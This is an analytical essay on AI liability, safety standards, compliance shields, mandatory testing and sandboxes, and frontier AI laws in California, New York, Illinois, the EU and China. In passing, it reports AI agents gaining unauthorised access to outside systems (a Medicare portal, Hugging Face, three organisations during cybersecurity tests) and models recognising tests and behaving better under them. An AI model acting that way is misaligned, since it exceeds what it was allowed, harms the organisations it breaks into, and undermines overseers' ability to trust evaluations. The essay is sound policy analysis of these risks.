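The people who create a risk often know more about it than a regulator does, which is a reason to prefer liability. In Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), for example, a regulator would know very little about the chance that a particular tree will damage a neighbour's garage. AI developers likewise know far more than any government about how they trained their models and what went wrong in testing. But OpenAI may not have known for almost eight weeks that its agent had broken into the Australian Medicare portal. An agency that received incident reports from every developer might notice a pattern in incidents that each developer had seen only once. Intelligence services may also know more than developers do about the criminals trying to misuse their models.

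A developer may be unable to pay for the harm it causes, or may escape a lawsuit. Both problems favour standards over liability, at least for catastrophes, because a regulator can fine the developer an amount it can afford without waiting for an attack or tracing it to a model.

Liability is usually cheaper to administer than regulation, because courts act only after an accident, while a regulator has to check everyone. The saving is large when a regulator would have to check millions of people with trees in their gardens, but only a few companies build the most advanced AI models. In the trillion-dollar example, the safety measure prevents $3 billion more in expected harm than it costs, so requiring it is worthwhile if enforcement costs less than $3 billion. Lawsuits are also expensive. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) cites estimates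 that victims receive only about half of the money awarded in tort cases, compared with 85% under the American scheme for vaccine injuries.

### Matching care to danger

Shavell's model covers all of these considerations except administrative cost. Firms can spend x on care to reduce the chance of an accident, p(x), but they differ in the harm, h, that an accident would cause. Each firm knows its own h, while the regulator knows only how h is distributed across firms. The level of care that is best for society, x\*(h), is higher for firms that could cause more harm.

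Under strict liability, a firm with assets y faces a lawsuit with probability q if it causes an accident. It therefore expects to pay q times the smaller of h and y, and takes as much care as a less dangerous firm should:

care under liability = x\*(q × min(h, y))

More dangerous firms take more care, but only until h reaches y.

The regulator cannot tell the firms apart, so it sets the same standard, s, for all of them. It minimises s + p(s)E(h), where E(h) is the average harm, which gives

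s\* = x\*(E(h))

This standard is too strict for firms that are less dangerous than average and too lax for those that are more dangerous. Liability alone is therefore better than a standard alone when firms differ widely and can expect to pay for most of the harm they cause. The standard is better when firms are similar, or when q or y is low.

Using both is usually better still. If liability leads the more dangerous firms to do more than the standard requires, the standard affects only the less dangerous ones, and the regulator can set it to suit them:

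1 = −p′(s) × (average h of the firms that the standard affects)

That average is lower than E(h), so the standard should be lower than it would be without liability. The less dangerous firms then waste less money on care, and the more dangerous firms stay as careful as before.

In Shavell's numerical example, harm is equally likely to be any amount from $10,000 to $100,000, and a firm that spends x dollars on care causes harm with probability p(x) = e^(−x/10). The best standard without liability requires each firm to spend $86 on care. The table shows how the best standard changes when firms are also liable.

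| Assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Most that any firm spends under liability alone | Best standard alongside liability | Firms that the standard affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | $89 | $70 | Those that could cause less than about $13,000 of harm |
| $70,000 | 65% | $84 | $76 | Those that could cause less than about $31,000 of harm |
| $60,000 | 50% | $80 | $86 | All |

Liability alone does better than a standard alone in the top row and worse in the bottom row. The bottom row is also an exception to the rule that using both is best. Liability is so weak there that no firm would spend more than the standard requires, so adding liability to the standard gains nothing.

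Shavell then considers a danger that the regulator understands better than firms do. Each firm knows part of the harm it could cause, but only the regulator knows whether the hidden remainder is $0, $10,000 or $20,000. If firms have $80,000 and a 90% chance of facing a lawsuit, the best standard alongside liability is $81 when the hidden harm is $20,000 and $70 when it is $10,000. When there is no hidden harm, the regulator should set no standard, because firms overestimate the danger and are already careful enough. A regulator with better information therefore has a reason to act even against rich companies, such as a developer whose founders underestimate the risk.

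### Why a standard may still need liability

A developer that has $100 billion and could cause a trillion-dollar disaster seems closest to the bottom row of the table. If so, a government that imposed a good standard could apparently abolish liability for catastrophes without making anyone less careful. But the firms in Shavell's model choose only how much care to take, while an AI developer also chooses what to build.

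If a regulator requires the $2 billion measure on the risky product, the developer can no longer make $7 billion by skipping it. The next table compares three versions of the requirement.

| Rule | Developer's gain from risky product with measure ($bn) | Developer's gain from safe product ($bn) | Product it builds | Society's gain ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure required on risky product, with strict liability | 5.5 | 5.8 | Safe | 5.8 |
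| Measure required on risky product, with no liability for developers that comply | 6 | 5.8 | Risky | 1 |
| Same $2bn cost imposed on both products, with strict liability | 5.5 | 3.8 | Risky | 1 |

With strict liability, the developer builds the safe product. The standard rules out the careless version of the risky product, and $0.5 billion of expected liability is enough to make the careful version less attractive than the safe product. A developer needs only $40 billion at stake to make this choice, compared with $220 billion without the standard. Liability that is much too weak to work alone can therefore work well when combined with a standard.

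If the developer owes nothing once it has complied with the standard, it builds the risky product. An ordinary negligence rule would have the same effect if courts accepted the safety measure as reasonable care. The developer with $100 billion would choose the safe product only if it expected to be held liable in more than 40% of the disasters that happened despite the measure.

The third rule fails because complying with it costs as much for the safe product as for the risky one. Even $0.3 billion of unnecessary costs on the safe product would make the developer indifferent between the two. A regulator that demands the same tests and paperwork for every AI system could therefore push developers towards the dangerous ones.

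Another way to discourage the risky product is to charge more for the accidents that a developer can afford. *Product Safety in the Age of AI* (Chen and Hua, 2024) models semi-autonomous products, such as self-driving cars, that can cause both ordinary accidents and a disaster too large for the producer to pay for in full. Making the producer pay more than the actual harm after ordinary accidents can correct its tendency to give the AI too much autonomy, and can leave society better off even if it discourages research. In the trillion-dollar example, if the autonomous agent also caused many small accidents and the assistant caused none, a little over $1.2 billion in extra damages would lead the developer to build the assistant instead.

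Chen and Hua find that a well-designed liability rule can produce the right amount of research when the research reduces AI's risks in general, but not when it is aimed at the extreme risk. In the later version, published in *The Economic Journal*, they add that regulations limiting the extreme risk can do better than liability in the second case. Liability probably falls short there because research that prevents only a disaster saves the producer little in damages, even if the producer would have to pay heavily for ordinary accidents.

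### Compliance shields

A compliance shield is a rule that frees a developer from liability if it met a set standard. With a shield, the developer builds the wrong product, as the second row of the table shows. A standard with a shield is still better than liability alone, under which this developer would skip the measure and society would lose $2 billion.

*An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009) makes the economic case for liability shields. Courts make mistakes, and the resulting uncertainty discourages companies from doing useful things. If innovation benefits society more than it benefits the innovator, the government may do better to set a safety standard in advance and reduce the penalties for companies that meet it, or sometimes remove their liability.

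The trillion-dollar example supports this argument if the developer captures less than about 31% of its products' benefits. The risky product with the measure is then the best option for society, and a standard with a full shield leads the developer to build it. Under strict liability, the developer would build the safe product instead. If the developer captures more, the shield does harm.

Developers may also accept a standard more willingly if they get something in return, and Ball's proposal relies on this. A government commission would license private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers once a year. Joining would be voluntary. Developers that met the standards would not be liable in tort when other people misused their models, unless they had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. A certified developer would therefore owe nothing for the criminal's worm. It could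 still be liable for harm from its own use of a model, for example if an agent escaped during an internal test. Ball wrote the proposal while a fellow at Fathom, which was promoting such schemes in several states, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025).

Ball compares AI developers to telephone and electricity companies, which do not pay for the crimes their customers commit. People will use AI for almost everything, so a developer that had to pay for all misuse would be paying for much of the harm in society. Ball also worries that judges and juries without technical expertise would write the first real rules for AI, and that one bad decision could set American companies back in their competition with China.

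The comparison with telephones is weaker in the case of the worm. A telephone helps a fraudster reach victims, but the model gave the criminal a skill they lacked, and the developer might have been able to prevent that. Ball also acknowledges that many of the industries with this protection are among the most heavily regulated in America, whereas AI developers could choose not to join the scheme.

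Many developers might stay out of a voluntary certification scheme. Suppose that certification requires the safety measure on the risky product, and that courts apply strict liability to developers without a certificate. The developer with $100 billion at stake expects to gain $7 billion without a certificate and $6 billion with one, so it joins only if the certificate brings in more than $1 billion of extra business. Ball expects corporate customers to value certification. A developer with more than $200 billion at stake would join for the legal protection alone. But a developer with more than $220 billion at stake would have built the safe product without the scheme, and the legal protection makes the risky product more profitable. Unless customers care about the certificate, the scheme improves only the decisions of developers with between $200 billion and $220 billion at stake, and it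 makes the decisions of richer developers worse.

The liability shield would do less damage under a negligence rule, because a rich developer that took reasonable care would build the risky product and owe nothing anyway. The shield would mainly give it certainty about what counts as reasonable care. An article in The Dispatch also points out that companies will join an opt-in scheme only if the alternative is unpleasant. A government that relied on such a scheme would therefore have less reason to improve liability law.

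Ball suggests two weaker protections for certified developers. Lawmakers could restore full liability above a threshold, such as $500 million of property damage, or they could presume that a certified developer took reasonable care and let victims try to prove otherwise. With a threshold, a certified developer would still be liable for a trillion-dollar disaster, so it would build the safe product. But the certificate would then be worth less to a developer that mainly feared catastrophic claims. *Liability for Misuse of Models*, a response to Ball, considers a threshold essential and proposes a much lower one of roughly $50 million to $70 million. A mandatory standard avoids this trade-off because the government does not need to reward developers for joining.

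California's lawmakers moved away from a liability shield in SB 813, a bill on private verifiers. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an earlier version would have presumed that certified developers had taken reasonable care. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. An Illinois bill that OpenAI backed would do the opposite of Ball's threshold. According to PPC Land (2026), it would protect developers from liability for disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion of property damage. It would remove liability for the disasters where developers' incentives are already weakest. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was unlikely to pass.

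### Ignorance, paperwork and capture

Suppose the developer knows whether the risky product has a 1% chance of causing the trillion-dollar disaster or is harmless, but the regulator does not. If the product is dangerous, requiring a costly safeguard leads the developer to build the safe product instead, and society gains $5.8 billion rather than losing $2 billion. If it is harmless, the developer buys a useless safeguard and society loses $2 billion. The requirement is worthwhile if the regulator thinks there is more than about a 20% chance that the product is dangerous.

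This calculation assumes that the regulator knows of a measure that works. Ball doubts that a government agency could keep up with AI, partly because Congress often fails to fund technical work. The agency that enforces export controls on AI chips, for instance, still relies on outdated computer systems. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that nobody else has adequate tests either, since experts cannot yet say when they have tested a powerful model enough to call it safe.

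A performance-based rule limits the risk and lets the developer decide how to stay within the limit, so the regulator needs to know less. It uses the developer's better knowledge and avoids imposing unnecessary costs on a product that is already safe. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes certifying AI systems against a numerical risk limit.

The risk is hard to measure. To be 95% confident that a safeguard fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure. That is feasible for a model's refusals of malicious requests, but criminals will look for methods that the testers did not try. Testers cannot measure the chance of a catastrophe through repeated trials, so regulators would have to limit something easier to measure, such as how often skilled testers get past the safeguards. This may be a poor guide to the real danger.

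Standards can also turn into box-ticking. According to *Bounding the Black Box*, companies currently show compliance by producing documents about their procedures, which make "no falsifiable claim about system behaviour". Outside auditors could check whether the safeguards work. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) notes that the leading developers already produce much of the evidence auditors would need, including test results, monitoring logs and incident records.

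*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) discusses a way to encourage developers to look for problems and disclose them. Companies that discovered a violation through auditing, reported it promptly and corrected it would face reduced penalties, except in some serious or bad-faith cases. This could be a much narrower shield than Ball's, because lawmakers could still make developers pay for any disaster that followed.

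Auditors also need to be independent of the companies they examine. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on Sen. Jerry McNerney's office website, reports that METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI to investigate OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. METR also relied on a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. This does not mean that METR was lenient, but it would be safer if auditors did not need favours from the companies they audit.

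The last objection is that large developers might capture the regulator and shape the rules to suit themselves. Ball explains that this can happen without corruption, because officials will tend to defer to companies that understand the technology better than they do. A large developer might even welcome an expensive standard. The $2 billion measure would cost Anthropic less than 2% of the cash it held before its share sale, but it would cost more than some start-ups are worth. Other industries could also try to influence the regulator. For example, professionals who compete with AI might lobby for a rule requiring a licensed human to review its work.

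Ball proposes a regulatory market, an idea developed by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The government licenses several private regulators, and each developer chooses one. The regulators compete on cost and efficiency, and may invent better methods, such as using AI to monitor AI. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2026) also favour a private approach, but with voluntary standards that many interested parties agree on through an open process.

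Developers in a regulatory market might choose the most lenient regulator. To prevent this, Ball would let the government revoke the licence of a negligent regulator, which would remove the legal protection of every developer that regulator had certified. A careful developer would then have a reason to avoid a regulator with careless clients. But the government might hesitate to use this power, because doing so would punish developers that had done nothing wrong. The government might also discover the negligence only after a disaster.

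A private regulator can be judgment-proof too. It loses its future income if it loses its licence, but it may have few assets to compensate victims. *Liability for Misuse of Models* proposes requiring private regulators to put up capital that they could lose. The government could also make certification compulsory, as a draft federal bill would for large developers. The Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), one of the draft's two sponsors, argues that private verifiers are more agile than a federal regulator. Compulsory certification would remove the need for a liability shield, but developers that chose their own verifiers could still look for lenient ones.

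The Dispatch warns that governments may lose their understanding of the technology if they leave its oversight to private bodies. They would then find it harder to notice if a private regulator became too lenient. To supervise one properly, a government would need enough experts of its own to repeat some of the tests.

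## Mandatory testing and approval before release

If a regulator cannot tell how dangerous a new AI system is, it can let a small number of people use the system before deciding whether to approve it for everyone else. Guerreiro and colleagues have modelled this policy in several versions of a paper since 2023. In the May 2026 version, they conclude that mandatory testing followed by approval gives society the best possible result, and that taxes on harm generally do not.

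### When to release a system

The model has two periods, the short run and the long run, and one developer, which has already built an AI system. In the first period, the developer can release the system to everyone or to a limited group. A limited release may reveal how much the system harms outsiders, and in the second period the developer can expand the release or withdraw the system. The developer bears only a small part of the harm to outsiders, and it may also consider harm less likely than the rest of society does.

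Let v be the system's value to a user, after subtracting any harm to that user. The developer is a monopolist and charges the full v. Each user also causes an expected harm h to every one of the N households, whether or not they use the system, and the developer suffers k times as much as a household. One more user is therefore worth v − kh to the developer and v − (N + k)h to society. Immediate release to everyone makes sense when the relevant amount is positive:

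developer releases if h < v/k

society gains if h < v/(N + k)

Suppose v is $100, there are 1,000 households and k is 1. The developer releases the system unless it expects each user to do more than $100 of harm to each household. The limit for society is about 10 cents per household, because that much harm to each of 1,000 households cancels out the user's $100.

Above that limit, a trial may still be worthwhile. Suppose there is a 20% chance that each user does $1 of harm to every household, and otherwise the system is harmless. The expected harm from each user is 20 cents per household, so society loses about $100 for each user in the first period. But if a trial shows that the system is harmless, releasing it to everyone in the second period is worth $100,000. In the model, bigger trials are more likely to reveal whether the system is harmful, with diminishing returns. Suppose a trial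 on m households does so with probability √(m/1,000). If the two periods matter equally, the best trial size is about 160 households, which gives a 40% chance of finding out.

| Society's expected gain ($ thousand) | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone and never withdraw | −100 | −100 | −200 |
| Release to everyone, withdraw if harmful | −100 | 80 | −20 |
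| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trial on 160 households, full release only if it shows the system is harmless | −16 | 32 | **16** |

An unregulated developer chooses the first row even if it agrees that the chance of harm is 20%, because its own $1 of harm is trivial compared with a $100 price. It would run a trial voluntarily only if k were above 500, perhaps because it feared for its reputation. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos as a real example of a voluntary trial.

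### Why taxes on harm fall short

Charging the developer for harm after it happens, as strict liability does, can correct its incentives. If the developer can pay and shares society's estimate of the risk, it runs the trial on 160 households. But if it puts the chance of harm at 1%, it expects to pay about $10 per user and earn $100, so it releases the system to everyone. It will withdraw the system if harm appears, so the outcome for society is the one in the second row of the table, a loss of $20,000.

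The regulator could instead tax the developer in advance for expected harm, using the regulator's own estimate. A tax of $200 per user would stop the developer from releasing the system to everyone in the first period. The developer would still choose the size of the trial, though, and an optimistic developer would include about 245 households instead of 160 because it expects the trial to go well. This mistake costs society only about $900, so in this example the tax does nearly as well as the best policy.

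To remove the remaining error, the regulator would have to charge optimistic developers more. Developers would then pretend to be pessimists, and the regulator cannot check what a company believes. And a single tax rate will be too low for some developers and too high for others.

### Why a limit on users works better

Testing and approval avoid this difficulty. The regulator allows at most 160 users in the first period, then uses the results to lift the limit or order the developer to withdraw the system. The regulator does not need to know the developer's beliefs, because every developer in the model wants at least as many users as society does and so goes up to the limit. A tax could achieve the same result by confiscating all the revenue of any developer that chose a different number of users, but that would in effect be a limit on users.

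The argument would fail for a developer that was more cautious than society. This cannot happen in the model, because the developer charges users everything the system is worth to them. A real developer that captured a fifth of the benefits and faced heavy liability might hold back a useful system, and a limit on users could not make the developer release it.

Financial regulators call a supervised trial of this kind a regulatory sandbox. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced one in 2015, and Guerreiro and colleagues report that more than 50 regulators have since adopted the approach. American and German transport authorities run similar programmes for self-driving vehicles. These programmes are good evidence that governments can administer sandboxes, but weaker evidence that sandboxes would contain the dangers of advanced AI, because a faulty payment app mostly harms its users,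 while advanced AI could also harm people outside the trial.

### Limited liability and the earlier versions

An appendix to the 2026 paper adds limited liability by assuming that a developer cannot pay more than its revenue from sales. In the example, a harmful system does $1,000 of damage to households for each user, but the developer can pay only the $100 it charged. Its expected liability is therefore $20 per user instead of $200, and it releases the system to everyone in the first period even if it agrees with society about the risk.

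A tax on expected harm fails too. It can take no more than the developer's $100, so each person in the trial costs the developer only the 20 cents of harm it expects to suffer itself. The developer would therefore "test" the system on all 1,000 households. Limits on the number of users still work, because they do not depend on how much the developer can pay.

In 2023, Guerreiro and colleagues instead recommended combining mandatory testing with liability. They found that approval alone was not enough, and that the combination came close to the best result even if the developer's liability was limited. Two changes to the model seem to explain why the recommendations differ.

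In the 2023 version, a trial reveals completely how harmful a system is. A developer that learns its system is very harmful withdraws it, because it knows damages would take all its revenue. In the 2026 version, some uncertainty remains after the trial, so limited liability again encourages the developer to gamble.

Second, the developer in the 2023 version also chose how novel to make its system, and more novel systems carried more uncertainty about harm. Approval kept the worst systems off the market, but the developer still ignored most of the harm from systems the regulator would approve, so it built something too novel. Making the developer liable for harm corrected this. In September 2024, Guerreiro and colleagues still warned that testing and approval might leave developers choosing the wrong level of innovation. The 2026 version omits this choice. Its result concerns how to release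 an existing system, and does not show that approval would lead developers to build one with the right level of novelty.

In the trillion-dollar example, a regulator that approves any product whose benefits exceed its expected harm would approve both the safe product and the risky product with the safety measure. If approval also shielded the developer from liability, the developer would build the risky one, as it would under a safety standard with the same shield. To prevent this, the government would have to keep some liability or let the regulator refuse a product because a better one was possible. The second option would require the regulator to judge products that nobody has built.

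Testing everything would also be wasteful. In Kellogg Insight's *The Dos and Don'ts of Regulating AI* (2024), Rebelo compares it to running a new clinical trial because an aspirin pill has changed colour, and suggests exempting systems that differ little from existing ones. But testing does not have to make AI systems less novel. In an example from the 2023 paper, society wants a more novel system than an unregulated developer would build, because society would test it first and withdraw it if it proved harmful.

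### Waiting for evidence or learning from use

In the 2026 model, there is no reason to run a trial if a developer cannot withdraw a system after releasing it, so the regulator approves systems below the 10-cent limit and bans the rest. Other economists have studied in more detail how fast a technology should spread when people may be unable to give it up.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, argue for adopting such technologies slowly. In their numerical example, a new technology has a 20% chance of leading to a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. Half of the industries using the technology at that point would be unable to switch back, and would suffer damage worth one to five times their output. Society learns about the risk as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. If no disaster has happened after 20 years, the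 chance that one is coming falls to 8%, and after 40 years to 3%.

An industry should adopt the new technology when the extra output exceeds the expected cost of being stuck with it after a disaster. If the technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, the formula for this rule implies that about 3% of industries should have adopted it by year 20, 29% by year 30, and all of them soon after year 40. If it improves 1.8 points a year faster, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster progress calls for slower adoption because a more powerful technology can do more damage, and because a short delay matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future.

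Companies that bear only part of the damage adopt the technology too early, and industries sometimes adopt it in the wrong order. For example, AI-generated disinformation might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. A uniform tax cannot change the order in which industries adopt the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore consider letting low-risk industries use it freely while keeping high-risk ones out until a set date. They call this a regulatory sandbox too, although it restricts industries instead of the number of users.

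Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that some harms appear only when people use a technology. Laboratory tests may not reveal, for instance, how students will respond to a chatbot that can write their essays. Delaying release would then postpone the benefits and teach people little. In Gans's model, the chance of discovering that a system is harmful equals the share of the population using it.

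The next table shows the share of households that should receive the system in the first period under each view. It uses the earlier example, in which each user gains $100 and a harmful system does about $1,000 of damage per user. Where society learns by waiting, a harmful system has a 40% chance of being exposed in one period.

| Chance that the system is harmful | 8% | 11% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
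| No way to learn | Everyone | No one | No one |
| Learning from use, developer can withdraw the system | Everyone | Everyone | Everyone |
| Learning from use, developer cannot withdraw it | 64% | 45% | No one |
| Learning by waiting, developer can withdraw the system | Everyone | No one | No one |
| Learning by waiting, developer cannot withdraw it | No one | No one | No one |

A system with a 15% chance of harm does more harm than good on average, but releasing it to everyone is still right if use is the only way to learn whether it is harmful and the developer can withdraw it afterwards. A system with an 8% chance of harm does more good than harm on average, but waiting is right if release is permanent and time will reveal whether the system is harmful. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore disagree with Gans mainly about how people learn, and this disagreement matters most when release is permanent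 or the chance of harm is close to the break-even point.

The case for small trials depends on how likely they are to detect harm for their size. In Gans's model, a trial on 16% of households has a 16% chance of detecting harm, so it has no special advantage over a full release. In the earlier example, it had a 40% chance of giving an answer. Small trials are probably this informative about faults that appear in ordinary use, such as an agent that deletes files, but probably much less informative about rare crimes. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* nonetheless argues for small experiments over a pause in AI development, because they can reveal harm early enough to limit the damage.

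If an AI model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can cut off access within minutes, but if it has published the model for anyone to download, it cannot get the copies back. Kellogg Insight adds that OpenAI could not undo ChatGPT's effects by withdrawing it, since many open-source applications already use the same kind of algorithm. A regulator could reasonably allow a trial on the developer's servers but demand much stronger evidence before the developer publishes the model. Even during such a trial, withdrawing the model would only prevent further harm, not repair existing damage, such as that done to hospitals by a worm.

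Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for learning both from use and by waiting. They find that the best policy is a speed limit, a cap on how much a developer can scale up its technology in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. This policy gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator does not know what the developer believes or exactly how its interests differ from society's. The developer in their model gains disproportionately from success, so if it wants to go slower than the limit, going slower is better for society too. The regulator must still set the limit based on its own estimate of the danger.

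### If the regulator is wrong

Guerreiro and colleagues judge every policy by the regulator's beliefs, so they assume that a developer who disagrees is wrong. If the optimistic developer is actually right and the chance of harm is only 1%, releasing the system to everyone would be worth $180,000 to society over the two periods. The trial on 160 households would be worth only $54,000, so requiring it would cost society $126,000. If the regulator is right that the chance is 20%, the trial improves on the unregulated outcome by $216,000. Assuming one of the two is right, the trial is the better policy if the chance that it is the regulator exceeds about 37%.

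This is a fairly low bar, but it comes from an example in which a harmful system does ten times as much damage as good. If the damage were smaller, the regulator would need to be more confident. The model also leaves out regulators that delay approval to avoid blame or that the industry has captured.

### If the trial misses the danger

A harmful system can also pass a trial. The trial on 160 households is worth running only if harmful systems pass less than about 22% of the time. At higher rates, the regulator should run a smaller trial, and above about 44% it should not approve the system even after a pass.

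There is reason to expect false passes. Developers have reported that some 2026 models show signs of recognising when they are being tested. A model that behaves better under test will pass too often, and repeating the test will not correct the error. A limited release is less prone to this error because the model is doing real work for real users and may be unable to tell that it is being tested. But developers will usually choose trustworthy customers, whose use of the model reveals little about what criminals would do with it. The regulator would therefore also need red-teaming, in which experts deliberately try to misuse the system.

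In the model, anyone who runs a trial gets its information without effort, and the public learns the result. A real developer has to look for harm, and may have little reason to look hard if its losses are limited. Limiting the number of users would not change that, so the rule would also have to specify what the developer must measure and who sees the results.

### If a small trial can do all the damage

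In the model, harm is proportional to the number of users, so a trial on 160 households is much less dangerous than a full release. This assumption is reasonable for political polarisation or widespread fraud, but it fits the worm poorly because one criminal with access to the AI is enough to cause the harm.

Suppose that a harmful system would do about $1 million in total damage however many people used it. The trial would then cost society about $184,000 on average, after counting the benefit to its users, and the information would be worth $32,000, so never releasing the system would be better than running the trial. For dangers like this, screening participants matters more than limiting their number, and the most important tests have to happen in isolation before any outsider gets access.

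Isolated tests also carry risks. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of about 141,000 of its cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

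Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards. Testers often need to do this to find out what a model can do, but it means the model is at its most dangerous during the test. Government testers face the same problem. The UK AI Security Institute reported in August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. In that case the testers had given the model internet access on purpose.

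The models in Anthropic's tests had instructions saying that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic concluded that they had discounted evidence that the systems were real. A model may therefore behave better than it otherwise would because it recognises a test, or behave recklessly in the real world because it thinks it is in one. Testers can reduce the first problem by making tests more realistic, but this may make it harder for a model to notice when it is no longer in a test.

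Anthropic's first search, which relied on an AI agent, also missed some records. The company found them in August while gathering material to share with METR, and they revealed a fourth incident from January. Anthropic had therefore held the evidence for about seven months without noticing it. This supports requiring outsiders to review test records, although Anthropic found the gap while preparing for a review rather than through the review itself.

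A law that requires more testing should set standards for the tests themselves, such as isolation from the internet and live monitoring. Liability could also make testing safer. A large developer could often pay in full for the damage from a test that goes wrong, so being liable gives it a reason to check its testing partners' work. A law that freed developers from liability for government-ordered tests would remove that reason.

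## Safety standards in force and under debate

No American or European law yet requires a developer to get a regulator's approval before releasing an advanced AI model. The American laws passed so far mostly require the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Several proposals in Congress would let the government set the required level of safety or block a release.

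### Publishing a plan

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million of annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), each company must publish a framework describing how it tests for catastrophic risks, applies safeguards, protects its models from theft and manages the models it uses only internally. The company must also summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

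The law sets no minimum level of safety for models. The developer in the trillion-dollar example would write its own framework, and skipping the $2 billion safety measure would be a violation only if the framework promised that measure. The developer could also withdraw an existing promise by publishing the change and a justification within 30 days. Because breaking a promise carries a penalty, developers have some reason to promise less.

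Supporters see these laws as a first step. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that governments should start by requiring transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, adds that companies hold much of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own precautions while officials check their claims and gather evidence for later rules. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined the California office that receives the incident reports. The argument is a fair answer to the worry that regulators know too little to write good standards, but it gives only a weak reason to expect developers to pay for safety measures now.

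A published plan might also matter in court. SB 53 leaves a developer's other legal duties in place, so complying with it does not shield the developer from liability. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, point out that American courts judge care by what is reasonable, even when an industry commonly does less. In a 1932 case, a court found a tugboat owner negligent for not having a working radio, although few tugboats had one, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could save. A hospital could similarly use one developer's published plan to argue that a rival should have taken the same precaution. The prospect of such a claim would influence rich developers more than the one with $100 billion at stake, which skips the measure even under a negligence rule.

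New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). It copies much of California's law but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator and makes large developers pay its running costs. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final Act omits this ban, which would have required developers to meet a safety level, though a vague one.

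Illinois followed with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which its governor signed in July 2026 (Northern Public Radio, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). According to Edinger's *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (2026), the act requires independent auditors to examine developers' safety practices every year. Audits make it harder for a company to ignore its own safety plan, but a weak plan will pass if the auditors only check whether the company followed it.

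### Meeting a safety level

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring a level of safety. It applies stricter duties to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. As Kierans and colleagues explain, the European Commission can also designate models trained with fewer calculations if they have an equivalent impact.

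Companies that provide these models must test them for systemic risks, including by trying to misuse them. They must also reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Meta refused to sign it, though the Act still binds the company. A company that signs chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, but it must explain them to the Commission's AI Office and must not release a model that fails them. The developer therefore proposes the safety level, as in California, but in Europe a regulator can reject the proposal, demand more safeguards or order the company to withdraw the model.

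Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering chatbots to the public. Under the official technical standard, a model must refuse at least 95% of a set of test questions that it should not answer. But the tests concentrate on political and other unlawful content, so a model could pass and still help a criminal write a computer worm. The rules also do not cover models that a company uses only internally.

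### What counts as a catastrophe

California and New York both define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

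The $100 billion worm might not meet the law's definition. The criminal who requested it was directing the model, so a court could find that there was human oversight, and the provision on expert help covers only weapons. An agent that attacked a hospital by itself would fit the definition better. A court might also not count lost income toward the $1 billion threshold, because the law counts only damage to or loss of property and excludes falls in share prices.

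The definition of a reportable incident is even narrower. Loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, causes a catastrophe, or involves a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk. The California Legislature's analysis lists this focus on actual harm among the late changes to the bill, along with a cut in the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the law became weaker after lobbying by the technology industry.

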